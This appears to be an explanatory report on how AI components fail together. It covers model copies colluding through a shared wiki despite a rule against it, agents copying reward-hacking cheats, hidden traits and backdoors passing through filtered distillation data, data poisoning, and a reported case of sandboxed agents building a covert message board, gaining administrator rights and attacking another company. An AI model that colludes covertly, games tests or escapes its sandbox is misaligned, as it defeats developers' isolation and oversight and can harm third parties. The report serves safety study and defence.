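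| Tests | Wrong results and crashes on the inputs tried | Faults on other inputs | Working out the right results |
| Analysers and sanitisers | Known patterns, such as illegal uses of memory | Mistakes in the program's purpose or logic | Sorting real faults from false alarms |
| Formal proof | Any breach of a stated property, on every input | Whatever the stated property leaves out | Stating the property exactly and proving it |
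| People | Results that make no sense for the people who need them | Subtle details, especially in long programs | Time and wages |

Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. Formal methods found security flaws in at least 62% of the programs, and the models made broadly the same errors. A developer who had one of these models review another's code would therefore have little reason to expect it to find those flaws. The formal analysis could find them because it relies on the rules of the language rather than on which code looks normal.

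Model reviewers can also change their verdict on a program when its behaviour hasn't changed. In another study that Ghanem describes, renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent, but an analyser that tracks what the program does would not have this weakness.

Tests give independent evidence only if their expected results do not come from the same source as the program. Many of the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment assumed that the smallest circle enclosing three points always passes through all three. A model that makes this assumption would repeat the mistake in its tests, and the faulty program would pass. A slow search for the smallest circle would give the correct expected results without relying on the assumption.

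People may know things that a model doesn't, but they are not automatically independent of it. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. People also cost more than automated checks. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws at an average cost of about $152 per task. A developer with a limited budget can reasonably use automated checks for the faults they cover and save people's time for the rest.

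### Why an error in the specification passes every check

Like a reviewing model, tests and formal proofs based on the specification would miss that it left out the rule about who may delete accounts. The tests would pass, and a proof would correctly establish that the program does everything the specification requires.

Adding independent checks does not help when the requirements are wrong, because each check misses that error every time. Suppose 1% of a program's requirements are wrong, the programmer implements another 5% incorrectly, and four independent checks each miss 10% of the programmer's mistakes. The checks reduce the programming errors from 5% to 0.0005%, but all the wrong requirements get through.

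Ambiguous specifications are easier to detect than wrong ones. Ron and colleagues used a specification that allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a program tests whether two numbers are nearly equal. Some programs used one and some the other, so comparing their outputs could reveal the ambiguity. If a requirement is clear but wrong, the programs won't disagree in this way unless one of the models flags it.

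To find the missing rule, someone has to compare the specification with what the software's owner needs. Ghanem gives this job to the person responsible for the requirement. He suggests testing their review like any other check, by planting mistakes in the requirements and seeing whether the reviewer notices them.

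## Whether separated copies can coordinate without an agreed meeting place

Copies of a model repeat one another's mistakes because they are similar, and that similarity could also help them choose the same moment, place or signal without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how people sometimes manage this.

### Focal points

Two strangers trying to meet in a city might both go to the main railway station at noon, even if they cannot contact each other and have not agreed on a time or place. Any place would work if both chose it, but the station at noon stands out to each of them, and each expects it to stand out to the other. Such a choice is called a focal point, and its salience is how much it stands out.

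A focal point can make people much more likely to coordinate than they would be by chance. If two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random, they match 1% of the time. People who win a prize for matching do better because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100.

Copies of a model have an advantage here. If two parties choose independently but with the same habits, and pᵢ is the probability that each picks option i, then

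probability of a match = sum of pᵢ² over all the options.

Two strangers who each picked one of ten landmarks at random would meet 10% of the time. A model that names one landmark on 80% of its runs and another on the remaining 20% would match its copy 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Copies have the same weights and often nearly the same prompt, while two people have different memories. If a model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, its copies would always match when given that prompt, even if neither had considered what the other would do.

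### How well models coordinate in pairs

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

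| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to, so shared habits account for most of their success at matching. But the models also adjusted to the task. They chose the number 1 about 6% of the time when any number would do, and 79% of the time when the aim was to match.

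Copies were much worse than people at choosing different answers from each other. When one copy thinks of an obscure city, another is likely to think of the same one. A plan that needs exactly one copy to act would run into this problem unless the copies had different roles, such as writer and reviewer.

Models also find some focal points harder than others. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. The models did badly when the obvious answer depended on culture or intuition about numbers. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, which is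 a poor focal point when each player sees the list in a different order.

Coordination is harder still when a signal has no fixed meaning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, or show the partner the animal for a guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, which worked when it played with itself. GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning, so the two models failed when paired.

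GPT-5.2 coordinated less well when the prompt described its partner as an identical instance. It paid to show the animal only 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light conveyed no information. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of information about the partner raised agreement by less than two percentage points. These results give little support to the idea that models coordinate by reasoning carefully about their copies.

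Newer models do much better when they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to two hours to write and test a program that would play a cooperative game with a program from a separate session. In one version of the card game Yokai, pairs of programs written independently by GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5 points and pairs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people. Programs written by models from different makers also worked well together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models wrote less compatible programs.

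The agents in that study were instructed to cooperate with strangers, and their programs could observe each other during a game and adapt, which a copy in a sealed sandbox cannot do. Still, the result suggests that the failures Hayler and colleagues found in older models will not persist in newer ones.

### A quiz that rewards a forbidden meeting

In all these studies the models had permission, and usually instructions, to coordinate. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies would find one another when a rule forbade them to share and the prompt never mentioned other copies.

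Every copy takes the same four-question quiz. Each question asks what share of workers in a particular US state have construction jobs. The answer counted as correct is a random number between 4 and 12, so no model can know it from training. Half of the copies have private notes with the answers to questions 1 and 3, and the rest have private notes with the answers to questions 2 and 4, so in every round half of the copies have the answer that the other half need.

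The copies run in separate sandboxes and share only a wiki that anyone taking the quiz can edit. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, a copy may add text to one page and then may read one page before answering. A copy that lacks the answer can get it only by choosing a title under which another copy has written it. The prompt suggests no titles and forbids sharing answers with others or using theirs.

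Tan and colleagues count one chance to collude for each copy that needs an answer in a round. The copy takes the chance if it reads a page where another copy wrote the right value and then answers correctly. The collusion rate is

collusion rate = chances taken ÷ all chances.

Four copies have eight chances to collude in a game, two in each round, so if they take two of them the rate is 25%. Measuring the share of games with any collusion would exaggerate the effect of group size. For one model, that share reached 99% with 16 copies, partly because a larger game offers more chances.

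The rate measures forbidden transfers of information, whatever the copies intended. One copy might write down an answer with no particular reader in mind, and another might look up a likely title without expecting a copy of itself to have written there. The answer has still crossed between sandboxes, which matters to a developer who relies on keeping them separate.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
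|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Results also differed greatly between models. Among the Qwen models, much of the difference came from how often a copy that had an answer posted it. Copies of the 8B model did so in 86–90% of rounds, and copies of the 32B model in only 3–7%. Copies of the 4B model posted most often, but they frequently ignored the answers they found, and many posted made-up numbers that misled other copies.

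### Why larger groups collude more

A copy that needs an answer reads only one page, but every copy that holds the answer is another chance that someone has written it there. Suppose that each holder has probability π of having posted the answer under the title that the reader chooses. If there are h holders and they act independently, the probability that at least one has done so is

1 − (1 − π)ʰ.

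Half of the copies hold each answer, so the number of holders, h, is half the size of the group. Suppose that 60% of readers choose a popular title and the other 40% choose titles that no holder uses. Each holder posts under the popular title 40% of the time. With two copies, a reader finds the answer 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. The rate rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.6²), or 38%, with four copies and to 59% with 16. Adding more copies barely raises it further, because 40% of readers still choose titles that no holder uses.

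A single matching page is enough for the copies to coordinate. If every copy had to make the same choice, coordination would be harder in a larger group. Once Qwen3-8B's copies had seen the answer, they used it 98–99% of the time.

Tan and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how groups would behave from how pairs behaved. They measured which titles two copies chose, how often the copies posted and how often they used what they found, then calculated the rate for larger groups, allowing for made-up numbers. For groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies of the five models in the table, the error was typically one or two percentage points and at most nine.

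A developer could therefore estimate the risk in a modest group by testing two copies, as long as the pair gets the same kind of prompt as the group, because small changes affect the result. When copies held fewer answers each, their notes were shorter and they chose different titles. For a group of 32 of these copies, the rate predicted from pairs with longer notes was 51%, but the measured rate was 62%.

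### What copies learn from earlier notes

Predictions based on pairs are less accurate for groups of 32 or more. At those sizes, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, and the typical error was seven points with 64 and 128 copies. Tan and colleagues attribute much of this to precedent, meaning that an option can stand out because others have already chosen it. For example, the strangers in the city might ignore the railway station if they saw a crowd waiting at the town hall.

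Seeing more notes from other copies made Gemma copies more likely to share. Some copies read a page in the first round but didn't have an answer until the second. In groups of 64, they posted that answer 38% of the time if the page had 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time if it had 32 to 63. To check that the page was the cause, the researchers put real pages from games with 64 copies into games with two copies. The posting rate in the two-copy games rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large groups.

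Gemma's copies seem to have posted because the notes on the page suggested that people on the wiki do so, rather than to return the favour for an answer they had found there. Notes containing the answer a copy needed raised the posting rate to 42%, while notes about a different state, which were no help to the copy, raised it to 65%.

In Qwen3-8B, precedent instead affected the copies that were reading. In pairs, 72 copies read a page in the first round that had no note from the other copy, and 23 of them then gave up on the wiki and guessed. None of the 28 that found the other copy's note gave up. Copies in large groups rarely find a page without another copy's note, and allowing for this raises the prediction for 128 copies from 75% to 86%, compared with a measured 87%. The explanation fits well, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing that their first prediction was too low. Outside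 the laboratory, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) found a similar pattern on a real wiki, where agents picked pages in proportion to each page's share of the recent activity feed.

### Rules, capability and mixed groups

Forbidding collusion reduced it in some models but not in others. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without a rule against collusion. Removing the rule raised the collusion rate of eight models by between 7 and 55 percentage points, lowered the rate of two and made no clear difference to four. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so in 55% of opportunities without it, so they could find one another but obeyed the rule against colluding. Gemma colluded more with the rule (73%) than without it (62%). The rule may have introduced the idea of colluding into the prompt, though the experiment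 does not establish this.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly colluded in either condition. They rarely used the wiki, and neither took more than 0.1% of its chances. Haiku's copies usually left an answer blank when they did not have it.

When there was no rule, the researchers found no clear trend between collusion and models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Under the rule, higher-scoring models colluded less, but this trend depended on the four Claude models. These results are not good evidence about what the strongest models would do in a large group, because the models ran with reasoning switched off or set low where possible, and the groups of 128 contained only open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

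Mixing models reduced collusion, because different models preferred different titles. Qwen3-8B most often wrote the state's name followed by "construction occupation share", a title that Gemma never used. Gemma favoured "Construction Employment Share", and the wiki distinguishes capital letters. Two Qwen copies chose the same title 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64%, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy matched only 5.4% of the time. In an even mixture, two copies chosen at random therefore match

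(0.25 × 30%) + (0.25 × 64%) + (0.5 × 5.4%) = 26%

of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the two models on their own.

All 11 mixtures of these models colluded less than the average of the corresponding single-model groups, weighted by each model's share. The benefit shrank as the mixtures grew, from 15 points with two copies of each model to 11 with four and 6 with eight. Copies found answers mainly on pages written by their own model, so each half of the mixture behaved like a smaller single-model group, and halving a group reduces collusion less when the group is large.

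Mixing models can also be worse than using only one of them. Eight copies of Qwen and eight of Gemma together took 60% of their chances, while 16 copies of Qwen took 58%, so replacing half of the Qwen copies with Gemma would not have lowered the rate.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Most teams of agents don't need to guess a page's title, because they work from the same code or project record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one agent's cheating appears in such a record. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They could submit honest code or report the fault. The only way to pass the test was to tailor the code to it, which their instructions forbade.

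Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases.

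Part of the effect comes from the cheat appearing to be permitted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Most still copied it, probably in part because the record also shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot.

Designs that rely on a reviewer to contain bad work can fail even when the reviewer rejects nearly all of it. In one experiment by Vaid, a reviewing agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would have stopped the cheating from spreading.

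Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and no work carried an "accepted" label. When honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents 2%. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had labelled it "accepted".

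The spread was not inevitable, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often such episodes begin in ordinary use.

### What this means for isolated components

Tan and colleagues' results weaken the argument that instances cannot collude unless they first agree on how. The copies had no agreement, and the prompt did not tell them that other copies were present. They also did not need to reason about a twin's choice, which is what makes silence attractive in the two-copy dilemma. Their shared habits were enough to lead them to the same page. A safety test on a single instance would miss this convergence, and a test on a pair would understate it for large groups.

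But the copies passed every quiz answer through a wiki they could write to. Without the wiki, the collusion rate would have been zero, because a random number in one copy's notes cannot reach another copy through fixed weights. The study shows how copies find one another within a shared medium, but it doesn't show that they can coordinate without a channel. This supports Drexler's advice to give components only the connections their tasks require. Closing the wiki gives more protection than forbidding its use or adding a second model.

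Developers cannot remove every shared medium, because a copy that reviews code has to read what the writing copy produced. Whether the two copies could coordinate through that code depends on how exactly their choices would have to match. Models can match a page title fairly easily, but Tan and colleagues cite other work in which models agreed less often on more exact targets. Vaid's agents did not need to agree on anything, because the cheat was already in code they could all read.

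Copies can collude in some ways without exchanging information. Two reviewers could each decide to say nothing about a flaw, and silence is an obvious choice for both. The closest evidence comes from the two-player experiments, where copies often made the same choice without communicating. The choices were harmless ones, such as cities and colours, so the experiments show that copies could converge on silence, but not that they would choose to hide a flaw.

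## Whether hidden traits pass between components through training data

Copies of a model cannot pass messages to each other through fixed weights, but one model's outputs can affect another if a developer trains the second model on them, even if the two never run at the same time.

### Why components learn from one another

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, discards the unsuitable ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student can learn from the text alone or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information. Developers often distill models for efficiency, as Scientific American reported. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* notes that distilling skills a model gained through reinforcement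 learning costs far less than the reinforcement learning itself.

A company might have its largest model write the training answers for both a coding model and a reviewing model, or train next year's reviewer on this year's reviews. Different companies can also use the same model as a teacher. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the answers used to train the open model Olmo 3 came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Any other model that learned from DeepSeek R1 therefore shares a teacher with Olmo 3.

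Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and to fine-tuning on example answers, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. It does not extend this claim to other companies' models.

### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

Filtering a teacher model's outputs can fail to stop its bad habits from passing to a student model along with its useful skills, even when the outputs have no visible connection with those habits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists, and this student began to favour owls too.

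Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the preference.

Harmful traits passed in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its student gave harmful answers after training on numbers the teacher had generated, even though the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. The misaligned teacher's student still became misaligned, while students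 of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the one with numbers, because developers train models on other models' reasoning.

The filter might have missed some hints, but Cloud and colleagues searched for them by hand and with language models and found no reliable sign of the traits. Tests with different student models are better evidence against missed hints. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, which should also have been able to learn from a readable hint. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both were developed from the same saved stage of training. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version Nature published in April 2026, therefore gives the condition for transmission as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

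### Why a shared starting point matters

In a hypothetical model with a single weight, w, the number output is 2w and the liking for owls is 3w. The teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training the teacher to like owls raises its weight to 1.1, which also changes its number output from 2 to 2.2. A student that learns to output 2.2 must raise its own weight to 1.1, so its liking for owls rises from 3 to 3.3. If separate weights controlled numbers and owls, learning to output 2.2 would leave the student's liking for owls unchanged.

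Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. This holds even though a real model has billions of weights and can match the teacher's numbers in many ways.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix describing how the training outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

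d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's new trait had no effect on the training outputs. If the models started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would also reflect all their other differences, and the step could go in any direction relative to d.

The theorem does not show how much of a trait passes over thousands of steps, but Cloud and colleagues demonstrated that a lot can pass in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, only to match the trained teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could classify digits afterwards, although it had not been trained on any images of them.

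### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Later researchers disagreed about when subliminal learning happens in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In their experiments with Qwen and Gemma models, transfer was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

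Transfer also depended on the prompt. Students trained under Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested under the same instructions, but in 13% when tested with no instructions. Cloud and colleagues had found the most consistent effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Nief and colleagues could not examine the method it uses.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations much as a steering vector would, and that training gave the student a similar shift. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed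 more than half of the effect. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

Both teams mostly used about 10,000 examples. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) used up to a million and chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank. Several of the earlier limits then disappeared.

| Earlier finding | What Feng and colleagues found |
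|---|---|
| Transfer peaks at a middle rank (Nief and colleagues) | For simple preferences, it is strongest at the lowest ranks |
| Full fine-tuning prevents transfer (Nief and colleagues, Blank and colleagues) | After full fine-tuning on a million examples, a student named owls 86% of the time |
| Transfer needs an optimizer that scales each weight's updates separately (Blank and colleagues) | Plain gradient descent works with 100,000 different examples, but not with 10,000 repeated ones |
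| Preferences for rabbits and frogs do not transfer in Qwen, and steering cannot produce them (Blank and colleagues) | Both transfer strongly at rank 1 |

Nief and colleagues' measurements were sound for their settings, but "artifact" was too strong a conclusion. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports an effect in a model that handles both images and text. The effect appeared at high ranks and, for a preference for cats, after full fine-tuning. These results weaken the steering explanation less, because it concerns what students learn more than which settings they need.

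Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little data and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, but that with more lists or fewer adjustable weights, the easiest way to fit them is to become more like the teacher. If so, a company cannot rely on a large training set to dilute a trait, at least when one teacher wrote all of it. A trait that appears only under the instructions used in training could also escape a test that uses different ones.

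### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for owls would do little harm if it passed to a code reviewer. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits can pass in the same way.

| Teacher's trait | Training data | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
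| Replies in French if the prompt contains a female name | Lists of numbers | No French replies | 23.5% in French with a female name, none otherwise |
| Cheats at a chess game it cannot win fairly | Lists of numbers | Cheats in 10.9% of games | Cheats in 58.3% of games |

The French replies are an example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The student learned both the behaviour and its trigger from data that contained neither names nor French. An equivalent backdoor in a safety reviewer would make it approve any code with a certain feature, and tests without that feature would not reveal it.

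These students never fully matched their teachers, and most of the experiments made transfer easier than usual. In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities. When the team used ordinary text for the backdoor instead, they needed 4.5 million lists rather than 90,000, and the rate of French replies peaked at 17%. Real training data is also more varied than the data in these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that transfer is possible and do not estimate how common it is.

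The results also limit the steering explanation, because the student had learned something that a single vector at one layer did not reproduce. The best such vector found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%. With it, the model got no answers right when the count was higher than any in the vector's training examples, while the student got 11.1% right.

A developer who checks only for the teacher model's exact trait can miss what the student model learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers, such as colours. In 75% of 900 cases, an answer other than the teacher's favourite gained the most. A teacher with a preference for emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

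### Traits that pass between different models

If traits passed only between models with a common base, a developer could prevent the transfer by building the reviewer on another company's model. This mostly works when the training data consists of lists of numbers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, and its letter counting did not improve, although it learned the task easily from direct examples. Feng and colleagues found some transfer from Qwen to Llama. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, the Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57–80% for Qwen students.

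Ordinary text is more of a problem because it can pass a preference to a different model even after filtering. For *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had a Gemma model answer everyday questions while favouring something such as Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin. They removed answers that mentioned the subject, then had a language model look for subtler hints. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference or a similar one. For example, some models trained on the pro-Stalin model's answers preferred Lenin. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that this kind of attack survived 11 defences, including having another model paraphrase every answer.

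But this text still contained clues. Asked for a metaphor for homework, the pro-Catholic teacher wrote "A thorny crown." Feng and colleagues searched the Catholic dataset for words such as "grace" and "reverence" and had a newer model recheck a sample. It rejected about half of the answers containing such words and 2% of the others. When the newer model filtered a new version of the dataset, students trained on that version named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest rank. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to come from faint meanings that any model can learn, whereas the numbers carried patterns specific to one base model. These findings are compatible but call for different precautions, since a better filter can catch more of the faint meanings and a different base model blocks most of the model-specific patterns.

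Traits can also pass unintentionally between different models. Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started from different weights, the model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. When trained on Olmo's original answers, it was less likely to do either. Removing the prompts most closely tied to each trait had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing the answers with Olmo's removed the trait.

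In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found much the same pattern with openly available models. Training on a Gemma model's answers raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, while having a different model answer those prompts lowered it to 9%. The blackmail did not pass to a smaller Qwen model, so students of the same teacher do not always acquire the same trait. These experiments did not test whether two students of one teacher fail together in a single system, but the results give a reason to expect it, even when the students have different base models.

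### Poisoned documents in shared data

Two models can acquire the same hidden fault without any teacher model if an attacker plants documents in text that both developers collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested how many documents this would take, using models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and datasets of between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on every model. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest, or nearly 11,000.

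Because the number of documents an attack needs stays constant across model sizes, one set of documents could affect every model whose developer collects it. Two companies might train their models separately and never exchange anything, yet both might download the same web pages, and their models would then learn the same response to the same trigger. Unlike ordinary errors from shared data, this fault is chosen by an attacker who knows how to set it off.

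*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the backdoor in the 2025 study only made models produce gibberish, and that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models. More useful attacks may need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that affected AI agents' actions and survived several later rounds of clean training. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, and at that share the attack became more effective as models grew. In the largest dataset of the 2025 study, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as that study's 250 documents.

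Companies also filter their data differently, so a poisoned page might reach one model and not another. The experiments make it plausible that two companies' models could share a backdoor, but they do not show that any do.

Such a backdoor would be hard to find by measuring how often two reviewers fail together. If both approve anything containing a certain phrase but otherwise miss flaws independently, a test on flawed samples without the phrase would give a coincident-failure ratio of about 1. An attacker who knew the phrase could still get any flaw past both reviewers by including it.

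### What isolation and lineage records can do

Isolation at run time can limit the damage from a fault that training has put into the weights, or from a habit of leaving messages for other agents, but it cannot remove either one. For example, a filter may remove the input that triggers a fault, and a reviewer without network access cannot send data out. To stop traits from spreading further, a developer would also have to control what enters the next round of training, including logs of the components' own work.

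To know which faults two components might share, a developer needs records of the models and data that each was built from. The Nature paper similarly suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

| Record | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and starting weights | Whether traits could pass through data that looks unrelated to them | Faults from data that different base models share |
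| The model that wrote each set of training answers | Whether two components share a teacher | Model-written text collected from the web |
| Sources and dates of the training text | Whether the same poisoned page could have reached both | Whether any page was poisoned |
| Filtering and rewriting | Whether developers deleted suspect examples or replaced the answers | Traits that the remaining data still carries |

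Lineage records show only which faults two components could share, so they are most useful for choosing tests. If a writer and a reviewer have the same teacher model, testers can check both for the teacher's known faults and related ones, using the instructions the components will have when deployed. If the records show that both learned from a source later found to contain poisoned pages, the developer knows to test or replace both.

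Many developers could not assemble such records today. *LLM DNA* describes the relationships among millions of existing models as often undocumented or unclear, and proposes tracing them from the models' behaviour. This could reveal undeclared relationships, but models from different developers also behave alike for other reasons. Even a careful company may not know every model whose output its own model was trained on, because text on the web is seldom labelled with the model that wrote it.

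## Whether shared infrastructure can be kept from joining isolated agents

Controlling what goes into training does not stop two running components from communicating through a server they both use. In the simulated wiki game, the researchers supplied the shared pages, but in 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate that nobody had meant to give them and used it to plan an attack on another company.

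### How a package server became a message board

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, and in most settings it intends to keep them isolated from one another. Many tasks need extra software, so OpenAI ran an internal package server that downloaded software from the internet and stored it, which let the sandboxes install it without a direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, many sandboxes used the same credential to log in to the server.

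The first notes came from agents that could not do their tasks. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note on the server asking for a copy. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let agents write to the server as well as read from it, so they did not have to break into anything.

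By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, relying partly on tips from the message board. In late June they gained administrator rights over the server. An alert on June 27 led security staff to the board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and closed the route agents had used to become administrators. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they put their messages in the names of folders, which an agent could create without logging in.

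### What the agents did with the board

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, or flag. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of these agents used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

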